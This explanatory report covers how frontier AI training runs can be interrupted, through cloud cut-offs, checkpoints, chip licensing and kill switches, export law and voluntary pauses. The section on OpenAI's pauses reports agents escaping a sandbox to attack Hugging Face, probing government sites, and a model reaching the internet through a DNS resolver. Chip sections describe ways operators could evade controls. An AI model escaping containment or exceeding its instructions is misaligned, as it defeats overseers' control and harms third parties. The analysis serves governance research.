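The unit had rented 18 megawatts, enough for around 9,000 chips at 2,000 watts each. Megaspeed gives Chinese customers remote access to its chips, but it isn't public whether any of them was training a model at this site. If DayOne used the full 90 days, a 90-day training run that began there on the day of the listing could finish.

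Some of the hesitation is financial. Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity for five to seven years, according to Tan, and a provider that breaks such a contract loses the income and may have to pay damages. A small provider can depend on one customer for most of its revenue. ByteDance's order in Norway accounted for about three-quarters of its provider's revenue that year.

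By late November, some chip sellers had told neoclouds that they would supply no chips if any of the capacity went to Chinese companies, according to *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia had earlier set the limit at half of a customer's chips. A neocloud that wants to expand may now choose to drop an existing Chinese tenant. If it did, the restriction on new chips would indirectly stop any run the tenant had in progress on the old ones.

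### What the customer keeps

A cut-off takes away the chips but doesn't erase the work, as long as the developer can reach a checkpoint. For a model with one trillion parameters, the full state of the run takes up about 16 bytes per parameter, or 16 terabytes in total. Engineers usually arrive at 16 bytes by adding up:

- 2 bytes for the working copy of each weight
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy
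- 8 bytes for two running averages that the optimiser keeps
- 2 bytes for the latest gradient, the calculated change to the weight, which a checkpoint can leave out

The time to move the file is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection:

16 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10^10 bits per second = 12,800 seconds

A 10-gigabit line, which is ordinary data-centre equipment, carries a trillion-parameter checkpoint in just under four hours. The checkpoint for a model the size of Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would take about ten hours. On a 1-gigabit line, the trillion-parameter checkpoint would take a day and a half.

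Real connections can be much slower. Huxiu describes four Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with 80 terabytes of training data on 60 hard drives, because sending it over the network could have taken months. Assuming two months for that transfer, a 16-terabyte checkpoint would have taken 12 days on the same connection. Finding a new cluster can take much longer than that.

The training data also has to be at the new site, and it can be larger than the checkpoint. Moonshot pretrained its K2 model on 15.5 trillion tokens (fragments of text), which take up 62 terabytes at four bytes per token. Most developers would already have a copy of their data, since they had to send it to the first cluster.

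Access to the checkpoint matters more than its size. When Nayara moved its email to Rediff, an Indian provider, Rediff could not retrieve the messages and data on Microsoft's cloud. A developer whose only checkpoints were in a closed account would also be unable to retrieve them, and might have to start training again. If it had copied a checkpoint elsewhere a week before the cut-off, it would lose a week of training. A provider that gives notice, as DayOne did, leaves plenty of time to copy everything.

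### What decides whether the run resumes

A developer needs a cluster with enough chips of a suitable kind, a fast network between them and an owner willing to rent it. Suppose a provider cuts off the example run on day 45, with half of its 90 days of work still to do. The finishing day is then:

45 + days without a cluster + 45 × (20,000 ÷ new chips, counted in H100-equivalents)

| What the developer finds | Days without a cluster | Run ends on day |
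|---|---|---|
| An equivalent cluster, quickly | 10 | 100 |
| An equivalent cluster, after a long search | 60 | 150 |
| A quarter as many chips, quickly | 10 | 235 |
| 20,000 domestic chips, each half as fast, with new software | 90 | 225 |
| A new data centre that takes 9 to 12 months to build | 274 to 365 | 364 to 455 |

The waiting times in the first four rows are assumptions. The last row uses Huxiu's figure for how long Chinese-backed operators have taken to build data centres in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and assumes they could also get the chips.

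The checkpoint loses its value if the wait is long enough. If algorithms improve threefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a developer could repeat the whole run with half the computation after about seven and a half months. From then on, starting again with better methods would be at least as quick as finishing the old run. A cut-off of that length would probably end the run, although the developer could still train an equally capable model later.

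If one provider drops a developer for its own reasons, the developer can still rent from others. Some spare capacity was available in late November. Stan reports that thousands of B300s had gone up for sale since the new rule and that B300 rental prices had fallen by about 7% in a month. An American start-up that lost a cluster of 2,000 chips could probably have replaced it. OpenAI would have had far more trouble replacing the more than 100,000 chips it used for GPT-6 Astra, because few clusters of that size exist and their owners are already using them.

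The November rule keeps Chinese developers from using most of these spare chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The firm expects that Chinese developers may train at home and serve users from abroad, the reverse of what they did before.

China has enough chips at home for a 20,000-chip run, at least on paper. If 1 million of its 2.7 million H100-equivalents are abroad, the run would need just over 1% of the 1.7 million left in China. But many of those are old, scattered among small sites or busy serving users. New capacity also takes time. Huxiu reports that Ulanqab, a computing hub in Inner Mongolia, plans 800 megawatts and that the first 120 take a year to deliver.

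Moving to a different make of chip adds another delay. Engineers moving a run between two Nvidia clusters mainly have to divide the checkpoint among a different number of chips and test the new network. If they move to Huawei's Ascend chips, they also need different low-level software and have to check that small differences in arithmetic don't make the training unstable. DeepSeek's failed attempt with R2 took months, but its later work on V4-Pro suggests that a developer could switch much faster if it had prepared its software in advance.

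### Runs spread over several sites

A developer that trains at more than one site doesn't have to find an entirely new cluster when it loses one. Google said in 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model across several data centres, and OpenAI said the same of GPT-4.5 in 2025. Late that year, Microsoft connected large AI sites in Wisconsin and Georgia so that a single job could run across them.

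The difficulty is the amount of data the sites must exchange. In ordinary synchronous training, each site sends the others its proposed changes to the weights after every step. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, that is 2 terabytes per step. A 10-gigabit-per-second line would take about 27 minutes to carry it. If a 90-day run has 200,000 steps, each step can take only about 39 seconds, so the line would be about 40 times too slow. Large developers solve this with dedicated fibre that is hundreds or thousands of times faster.

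The sites can also exchange results less often. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. With one exchange every 100 steps, the sites would have 65 minutes for a transfer that takes 27 minutes. The copies diverge between exchanges, so the developer may need more computation to reach the same result. The publicly known runs over ordinary internet connections have been far smaller than frontier runs.

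Training at several sites weakens a cut-off only if different providers control them. If a developer used 10,000 chips at each of two sites and lost one site on day 45, it could finish at the other on day 135. Both providers would have to act to halt the run. Microsoft's linked sites have the same owner and are in the same country, so one company could stop a run that used both.

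## Can chips be made to stop on command?

A cloud provider can cut off its customers, but no provider can cut off a developer that owns its chips and data centre. Some researchers propose covering both cases by building the control into the chips, so that a chip stops computing when a regulator withdraws its approval. No major chipmaker has announced an AI chip with such a function. The tracking software that Nvidia is introducing reports a chip's approximate location but does not stop the chip from running.

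Many recent chips could probably support a simple stop command after an update to their firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip. But someone has to install the update, and an operator in the middle of a training run has a strong reason to delay it.

### How each mechanism would work

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing international AI agreements. Four include kill switches, three include offline licensing, and five include limits on the connections between chips.

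Offline licensing would work in four steps:

1. The chipmaker gives each chip a unique identity and stores the regulator's public key in it.
2. The operator requests a licence for each chip, and the regulator signs it with a private key that only the regulator holds.
3. The operator loads the licence onto the chip, which checks the signature. This needs no connection to the internet.
4. The firmware counts down the licence period. When it ends, the chip stops computing, or slows drastically, until it receives a new licence.

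The regulator can therefore stop a run by letting the licence expire, and the operator can't prevent this by disconnecting the chips from the network. But the chip needs a reliable way to measure time. If it relied on the server's clock, the operator could set the clock back. A protected counter inside the chip would avoid this, but it might count only the time when the chip has power, in which case a week spent switched off wouldn't count against a cluster's licence.

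With remote disabling, often called a kill switch, a chip runs until it receives a signed command to stop, and whoever holds the signing key decides when to send one. The command could take effect within seconds, but an operator could block it by disconnecting the cluster from outside networks, which a training run at a single site doesn't need. A chip could be designed to stop whenever it loses contact, but that would amount to a licence that has to be renewed very often.

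A chip with a cap on total computation counts its operations and stops at a set limit until whoever holds the key raises it. In the example run of 20,000 chips, each chip performs about 3 × 10^21 operations in 90 days. With a cap of 10^21 operations per chip, the run would stop after 29 days. The developer could work this out before starting and spread the run over about 62,000 chips to stay within the cap.

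Caps are also hard to restrict to large training runs, because a chip's operation count doesn't show whether it is training a model with 20,000 others or serving users. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would limit training runs to 10^24 operations. Holding a 20,000-chip cluster to that limit would require a cap of 5 × 10^19 operations per chip, which any busy chip, including one serving users, would reach in about 35 hours.

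Other designs limit which chips may be linked. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes "fixed set" mechanisms, among others. In one possible version, each chip holds a signed list of partners and exchanges data at full speed with them but only slowly with all other chips.

If a regulator could impose such sets on day 45 of a run, with 10 gigabits per second between them, each exchange of a trillion-parameter model's updates would again take about 27 minutes. The remaining 45 days of work would then take around five years. DiLoCo, which exchanges updates only once every 100 steps, would cut that to about 64 days, plus any extra training the method required. But with DiLoCo, each set would have to hold the model's full training state, which takes more than 80 chips with 192 gigabytes each, unless the developer moved part of it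 to slower memory. Small sets would therefore be much harder to work around than large ones. If the chipmaker fixed the sets before delivery, however, the limit would prevent a large run from starting but could not interrupt one.

Location checks depend on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its own private key, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within one millisecond means the chip is at most 100 kilometres away. Delays can make a chip seem farther away but not closer. But an operator who extracted the chip's key could have another machine answer from the approved site.

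The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but often not Johor from Singapore. A location check also would not reveal that a Chinese company was training on the chip remotely. It could stop a run only if combined with another mechanism, such as a regulator refusing to renew the licence of a chip in the wrong country.

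| Mechanism | Who holds the keys | Effect on a run in progress |
|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing | Whoever signs the licences | Stops it after at most one licence period |
| Remote disabling | Whoever signs the stop command | Stops it at once if the command arrives |
| Cap on total computation | Whoever can raise the limit | Stops it at a point the developer can predict |
| Limits on linking | Whoever signs the list of partners | Slows it severely if the list can change during the run |
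| Location check | Each chip holds its own, and the vendor or an agency runs the servers | Reports only |

### How fast would expiring licences stop a run?

Suppose the 20,000 chips hold 30-day licences with evenly spread expiry dates, and the regulator stops renewing them on day 45 of the run. One licence then expires every 2.2 minutes. The first chip stops within about two minutes, 1% have stopped after about seven hours, and half after 15 days.

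An unprepared operator would lose the whole run almost immediately. Restarting after losing a chip often takes more than ten minutes at this scale, so the next licence would expire before the run could resume.

But licences expire on known dates, unlike chips that fail. The operator could remove about 667 chips each morning, before their licences ran out, and restart the run once a day on the rest. If P is the licence period in days, the share of chips still licensed after t days is 1 − t/P. Adding this up over the whole period gives:

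work still possible = P / 2 days at full strength

With 30-day licences, that is 15 days of work, or about 14.5 after allowing for the daily removals. A run with ten days of work left would still finish, but it would take about 13 days. The example run has 45 days of work left, so it would stop with about two-thirds of its computation done.

This assumes that the operator can use every licensed chip. If expiry dates were random within each eight-chip server, and one expired licence idled the whole server, the cluster could do only 3.3 more days of work. If one expired licence idled a whole rack of 72 chips, the cluster could do only about ten more hours of work. Operators would therefore want all the chips in a server or rack to expire together, while a regulator that wanted to stop runs quickly would scatter the dates.

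If all 20,000 licences expired on the same day, the run would continue at full speed until that day, which could be up to 30 days after a regulator stopped renewing them. If the regulator stopped at a random moment, the wait would average 15 days.

| Licence period | First chip stops after | 1% have stopped after | Work still possible | Longest wait if all expire together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 4 seconds | 14 minutes | Half a day | 1 day |
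| 7 days | 30 seconds | 1.7 hours | 3.5 days | 7 days |
| 30 days | 2 minutes | 7 hours | 15 days | 30 days |
| 90 days | 6 minutes | 22 hours | 45 days | 90 days |

The second, third and fourth columns assume evenly spread dates. With 90-day licences, the example run could only just finish, on day 135.

One-day licences would be easy to issue, since a computer can sign thousands in a second. But a fault in the licensing system would stop every chip within a day, including chips used to serve users or for medical research. Thirty-day licences would give the regulator more time for repairs, because only about 3% of chips would stop each day during a fault.

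After the last licence expired, the developer could still load its checkpoint onto chips that have no licensing function, if it could find enough of them.

### Firmware updates and new chips

A licensing function in firmware needs at least three security features in the chip. The chip must reject firmware that the manufacturer hasn't signed, refuse to roll back to an older version, and have protected memory for the licence and the counter. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2024 design by James Petrie that relies on features like these. Petrie judged that Nvidia's H100 probably has them and that such chips could support offline licensing within a year.

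Older chips are harder to control. Koopmanschap and Barten note that these chips lack built-in security and say it's an open question whether outside equipment could monitor all of them instead.

Even on a suitable chip, the old firmware keeps working until somebody replaces it. Operators of large clusters often avoid updates during a run because a new version can introduce faults. A government could order them to install the update, but if it had the power to enforce that order, it could also order them to stop training. The update would help mainly with later runs, since the government would no longer need an operator's cooperation each time.

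Firmware is also weaker protection against an owner who can open the server. Suppose a technician could disable the licence check on one chip in an hour. A hundred technicians working eight-hour days would need 25 days to unlock 20,000 chips, which is a serious delay but feasible. If they found a flaw they could exploit through software, they might unlock the whole cluster in an afternoon. New chips could resist physical attacks better, with tamper detection and the counter built into the processor.

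Replacing the world's stock of AI chips would take years. If that stock reaches 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, factories will be adding about 10 million a quarter. At that rate, replacing it all would take about 15 months, even if a finished design were ready and every new chip replaced an old one.

Without forced replacement, the old chips would stay in use for much longer. If every chip sold from the start of 2028 had the new function, older chips would make up only about 16% of the world's computing power two years later. But that would still be around 125 million H100-equivalents, minus any that owners had retired, and a training run on 20,000 chips would need a tiny fraction of them. If chips last three to six years, owners would retire the last old ones between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033.

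### What exists now?

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, July 2025) rated how ready various controls were. The three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates halting the development of superintelligent AI. "High" means that no technological hurdles remain, "medium" that real-world use would take significant effort, and "low" that no functional prototype exists.

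| Control | Readiness in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Tracking shipments through manufacturers and distributors | High |
| Controls at the data centre, such as chip kill switches and limits on connections | High |
| Location tracking built into hardware | Low |
| Monitoring or restricting use through hardware-enabled mechanisms | Low |
| Monitoring or restricting use through software | Low |

Kill switches are probably rated high and hardware-enabled mechanisms low because of a difference in access. Someone with authority inside a data centre can switch chips off with ordinary equipment, whereas a function inside the chip has to work even if the owner tries to disable it. Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that credible mechanisms for a pause already exist, but they also say that those involving hardware changes are not all ready for deployment.

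Location tracking has advanced since then. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The software covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and estimates their location from server data and communication delays (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). That is well under 1% of the world's AI chips. Voltgrid News reported that Nvidia had given no start date for the requirement.

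So the low rating for location tracking is at least partly out of date, although Fleet Intelligence is software that the operator runs, not a protected function of the chip. Published accounts describe monitoring but no command that would stop a chip. Cloud providers must join the monitoring programme to qualify for official partner status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. An operator that switched the software off could lose that status, and perhaps future chips, but its current run would continue.

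No product seems to offer offline licensing for whole AI chips. Nvidia sells software that lets several virtual machines share one chip, and this software slows down if it can't renew its licence. Large training runs normally use whole chips, so they don't need it.

### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is close to requiring checks on exported chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to have some way to verify that AI chips have not gone to a prohibited country. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, by a vote of 42 to 0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the government $12 million through 2031, for the equivalent of ten full-time employees at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

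Representative Bill Huizenga, the bill's sponsor in the House, offered a detailed version as an amendment to the annual defence bill in June. Under the text in Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, exporters could comply in several ways:

- periodic inspections or inventories at the data centre
- periodic statements by an American or other reliable company that controls the chips and can account for all of them
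- location checks that use timed signals to a trusted server

The Commerce Department could also accept other methods that reliably show a chip has not been diverted. It would have 270 days to propose regulations and a year to finalize them. Like existing export controls, the requirement would apply only when someone exports, reexports or transfers a chip, so it would not cover most chips already installed abroad. Chips in the United States would be exempt.

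The June text also says that it doesn't direct the department to require a kill switch, geofencing (a function that disables a chip outside an approved area) or physical changes to hardware for location checks, though this wording doesn't forbid them. The department would have to study stronger measures within two years, including ways to prevent unauthorised use, and could then take up to two more years to require them for newly exported chips. Even if the department chose to require a stop function, it might not be mandatory until about the end of 2030.

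Supporters expect the checks to make some exports easier. The original *Chip Security Act* (Rep. Huizenga's office, 2025) says that better detection of smuggling could allow more flexible controls and larger shipments to partner countries. Senator Tom Cotton, who sponsors the Senate version, suggested testing the idea in Malaysia. A letter from his office (2025) proposes faster customs clearance for chips with anti-diversion software or firmware.

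*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach the Act and two other export-control bills to the defence bill. Negotiators released the combined text on 8 December. *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (Techkoll, 2026) explains that the bill still needed final votes in both chambers. It would then need the president's signature. If it becomes law in December and keeps the June deadlines, the tracking rules would be due by December 2027, long after a 90-day run now under way has ended.

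Another bill in the package, the AI Overwatch Act, could matter sooner for Chinese developers. Faisal reports that it includes language on Chinese companies' remote access to chips in foreign data centres.

### The dispute over kill switches

In August 2025 Nvidia publicly objected to a stop function, saying its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (reported in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips*, 2025). It argued that such features would give hackers a way in and that no secret backdoor can be a good one.

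On 31 July, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia therefore had a commercial reason to reject kill switches, but its security argument should still be assessed on its merits.

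That argument is strongest against remote disabling. Someone who stole the key for signing stop commands could shut down every chip that received one, whereas someone who stole the key for signing licences could only keep chips running that should have stopped. An attacker could still disrupt the licensing system to prevent renewals, but with 30-day licences and spread expiry dates, chips would stop gradually enough to leave time for repairs. Licensing is therefore safer than remote disabling, but it could take up to 30 days to stop a chip.

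A licensing function also doesn't have to be secret. The chipmaker could publish the design, let outside experts test it and tell buyers about it before the sale. Many phones already have a function that lets the owner lock a stolen one remotely, though a government, rather than the owner, would control a chip's licence.

Openness wouldn't satisfy a Chinese buyer whose main worry is who holds the key. Washington and Beijing could share control by requiring signatures from both. If every licence needed both signatures, either government could stop a run by withholding its own, whereas requiring both for a stop command would let either keep the run going. Shared licences therefore seem much better for a treaty that aims to halt training, though they would also let each government stop the other's chips.

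Without such an agreement, built-in controls give foreign buyers a reason to choose other chips. Beijing called the plan to add the three bills to the defence bill a threat to global supply chains, Chow (2026) reported in July in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. A Chinese developer that expected Nvidia's chips to carry a stop function could stockpile older ones or switch to Huawei's sooner, and the clusters that the United States most wants to control would then lack the function.

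Nvidia's objections to tracking seem weaker than its objections to kill switches. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Act, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays the interview, notes that Nvidia never put this in writing and didn't respond to questions about it. But Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes Foster's account easier to believe.

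### What a vendor can already withhold

Even without a new kind of chip, Nvidia can pressure an operator by withholding drivers (the software through which a server controls its chips), software licences, security fixes and technical support. A government could also restrict these by treating them as exports of software or technology.

A running cluster needs very little of this from day to day. The drivers and mathematical libraries are already on its servers, and they keep working without the vendor's approval. Common training frameworks such as PyTorch are open source. If the developer has to reinstall a server, it can use a saved copy of the software. Subscription tools that check their licences online are more exposed, so a developer that used one to schedule its jobs might have to stop the run while it switched to another tool.

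Suppose a cluster of new hardware still depended on the vendor's engineers, and losing them cut the share of time spent on useful training from 97% to 80%. If that happened on day 45 of a 90-day run, the remaining work would take about 55 days instead of 45, and the run would finish about ten days late.

Over several years, unpatched security flaws would accumulate, and new training software might stop supporting the old drivers. A developer could probably put up with both until its current run finished.

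## Which measures outside the supply chain can stop a run?

A developer can stop its own training run within minutes. Whoever controls the site can do the same by switching off the power. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 and abandoned one run.

Governments could physically halt a run just as easily, but their legal authority to do so is much weaker. No law in the United States, the European Union or China appears to expressly allow officials to halt a training run because the model might be dangerous. Officials might be able to adapt several existing laws, but a company could challenge most of these uses in court.

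The table leaves out closing a rented cloud account and disabling chips remotely.

| Measure | Who can act | Authority | Speed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own decision | Managers, or engineers on duty | Control of the run | Minutes | Work since the last checkpoint, and idle time |
| A government order to the developer | A ministry, regulator or court | Mostly untested for training | A day to several months | The same, plus any penalties |
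| Cutting the site's electricity | The site's operator, the utility or a government | Contracts and emergency rules for the grid | Seconds to days, depending on backup power | Everything else running at the site stops too |
| Cutting the site's outside network | Network companies or a government | Wartime communications powers in the US | May not stop the run at all | Remote access and users' services |
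| Emergency shutdown under an agreement | The governments that sign it | A treaty that does not yet exist | Minutes to hours once they decide | Possibly every job in the facility |

### OpenAI's two pauses

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI discovered that AI agents it was testing had escaped their sandbox, a closed-off digital environment, and were attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. This pause began in late July, and OpenAI announced it on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

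Pretraining doesn't require a model to attempt tasks or use tools, and the August statement doesn't mention a pause in it.

OpenAI then reviewed each job separately before letting it resume. On 18 August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run and many jobs involving Astra, the model later released as GPT-6 Astra, were still paused. The large run went ahead on 28 August under new security requirements, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Some smaller experimental runs remained on hold.

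It is unclear whether that large run had started before the pause. In August OpenAI called it "planned", but in September the company said it had "restarted" the run. If the run had not started, this part of the pause postponed it.

At the price Tencent would have paid Oracle, two weeks' rent for 20,000 idle chips would be about $11 million. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security work. Liu (2026) reports in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said the pause would affect later releases but that he still expected a new model soon. Liu also reports that online commenters suspect companies could use safety pauses to explain away training runs that are going badly. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a pause was for safety or to hide a failing run.

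News reports differ on why OpenAI paused training a second time in late September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) connects the pause with agents that had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. OpenAI's incident report gives a different cause. On 20 September, a model that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to send queries to a public chatbot through a DNS resolver, a service that translates website names into numerical addresses. OpenAI said it would resume training only after it had "validated that the gap is resolved" and tested the system further, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026).

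The run involved in that incident is the clearest public example of a halt in the strict sense. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided not to resume training the model and planned a new run with improved alignment. The company may still have the checkpoints but chose not to continue from them. It has not published the size of the run or how far it had progressed.

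Stopping the run took longer than it should have. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. The procedure OpenAI had described in August gave staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm on the most serious alerts. If they couldn't, they were expected to pause the activity. If this alert was one of those, they stopped the run about two hours late.

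OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models in October, after barring internet access during frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The second pause therefore lasted between one and five weeks.

Both pauses depended on OpenAI's willingness to stop. OpenAI also voluntarily told the US administration that it would delay Astra's release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic had committed to pausing training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, but dropped that commitment in February 2026.

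Competition makes such promises hard to keep. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about the pressure on companies and countries not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a wider slowdown. Companies that coordinate a pause themselves also take a legal risk. TechSpot reports that by late September, Altman's support for a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development had helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

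### Anthropic's delay

Amodei had made that call in a September essay. In the sequel, on 30 November, he disclosed that Anthropic was delaying a training run of its own (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

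StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the announcement in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. The word "paused" is misleading, because that pretraining run had not begun. Like a late chip shipment, the delay postponed the next run but allowed an existing one to continue.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, modelled the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group's response, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible.

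Six weeks is how long Anthropic delays one run, while the forecast is about when dangerous capabilities will arrive. During the delay, Anthropic continues its smaller-scale research and its competitors keep training.

Halting a run in progress could have a similarly small effect. Final training runs use a minority of developers' research computing, so a company ordered to stop only the run could move the chips to experiments. It would lose time on that model but might learn something useful for the next one.

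### What an American order could rest on

The president has broad emergency powers over private companies, but Congress didn't write them with training runs in mind.

**The Defense Production Act** lets the president put defence orders ahead of other work and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. The president could perhaps claim a cluster's computing time for the military, displacing a training run. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the act to require reports on large runs, a much milder step than stopping one.

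**The International Emergency Economic Powers Act** lets the president block transactions and property with a foreign interest after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The president could use it against a Chinese developer's rented cluster in the United States, but it would be much harder to use against an American company training on its own chips in Texas.

**State law** is no more direct. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't authorise the state to stop training. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have barred developers from starting to train a covered model until they were able to shut it down promptly, including any training in progress. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

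If the government used one of these powers anyway, the company could ask a federal court to suspend the order. A judge can rule on an urgent request within days, but the full case could outlast the run. The order would then mainly affect whether the run continued during the lawsuit.

Members of Congress were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August 2026. Amodei has proposed five principles for a federal law (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). They include outside evaluators with the same access as employees, and a speed limit to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement. The evaluators could learn of a dangerous run in time for it to be stopped, but they would need someone with the authority to act on their warning. In early December the principles were still proposals. Condon reports that President Trump said in September that the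 United States would not be "putting on brakes".

### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026

Export controls have already forced an American AI developer to act quickly. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used them to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, says they were off the market for twenty days. The withdrawal must therefore have taken effect within about a day of the order.

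The Commerce Department can use its export powers this quickly because it doesn't have to write a general rule first. Its export-control agency, BIS, can send one company a letter requiring a licence for certain exports, effective immediately. It used such a letter in August 2022 to restrict Nvidia's sales of A100 and H100 chips to China.

The action concerned finished models because those were the ones available to foreign customers. An export agency can try to regulate a model sold worldwide, although the legal basis is disputable because BIS has long held that using a program remotely is not an export. A model still in training has no customers, and its computation may all take place in one building.

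The same power could reach training indirectly in at least three ways:

- **Foreign employees.** Under export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country. If BIS put a model's weights or training methods under control, some engineers would need licences to keep working on the run. Citizens and permanent residents would not, so the company could continue with a smaller team.
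- **Foreign sites.** Sending controlled weights to a data centre abroad would be an export. A licence requirement could therefore disrupt a run spread over several countries, or prevent a developer from moving its checkpoint to a foreign cluster.
- **Future sales.** The government could warn a developer that it would block the finished model. The run could lawfully continue, but the company might decide not to spend more money on it.

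The first two would require BIS to create a new control on the technology involved, because its November rule removed the special export category for advanced model weights. None of the three is an order to shut down a domestic run. The June action is better evidence of how quickly a company obeys when the government threatens its business than of a legal power over training.

### European and Chinese law

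The EU's AI Act mostly regulates models once they are on the market, and it exempts research, testing and development before then. The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can also require a company to reduce a serious systemic risk from a model. It might argue that this power covers further training of a model already on sale, but it has not tested that argument. A voluntary code of practice under the Act goes further, because companies that sign its safety chapter promise to continue developing a model only if they themselves judge its systemic risks acceptable.

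European data-protection law can restrict training more directly, because regulators can ban a company from processing personal data. In August 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission went to the High Court over X's use of European users' public posts to train its Grok models. Within days, X agreed to suspend using that data. The company could still train Grok on other material, so the case did not stop training. The case also concerned privacy, and a regulator would struggle to use the same law against a dangerous model trained on lawfully obtained data.

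China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public, so a training run in progress is usually exempt. China's cybersecurity and data security laws allow officials to suspend a company's business for violations.

In practice, Chinese officials rely less on specific statutes than American or European officials do. They had already urged Tencent to support domestic chips and encouraged DeepSeek to train on them. A large Chinese developer told to stop a run would probably comply, and it would have little chance of overturning the instruction in court. Whether the Chinese government stops a run depends mainly on whether it knows about the run and wants to stop it.

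### Electricity and network connections

Cutting all power to a cluster stops training immediately, but cutting only its connection to the public grid may not. Batteries usually cover the first few minutes, which may be long enough to save a checkpoint, and some sites then switch to diesel generators. Others get most of their power from their own gas turbines.

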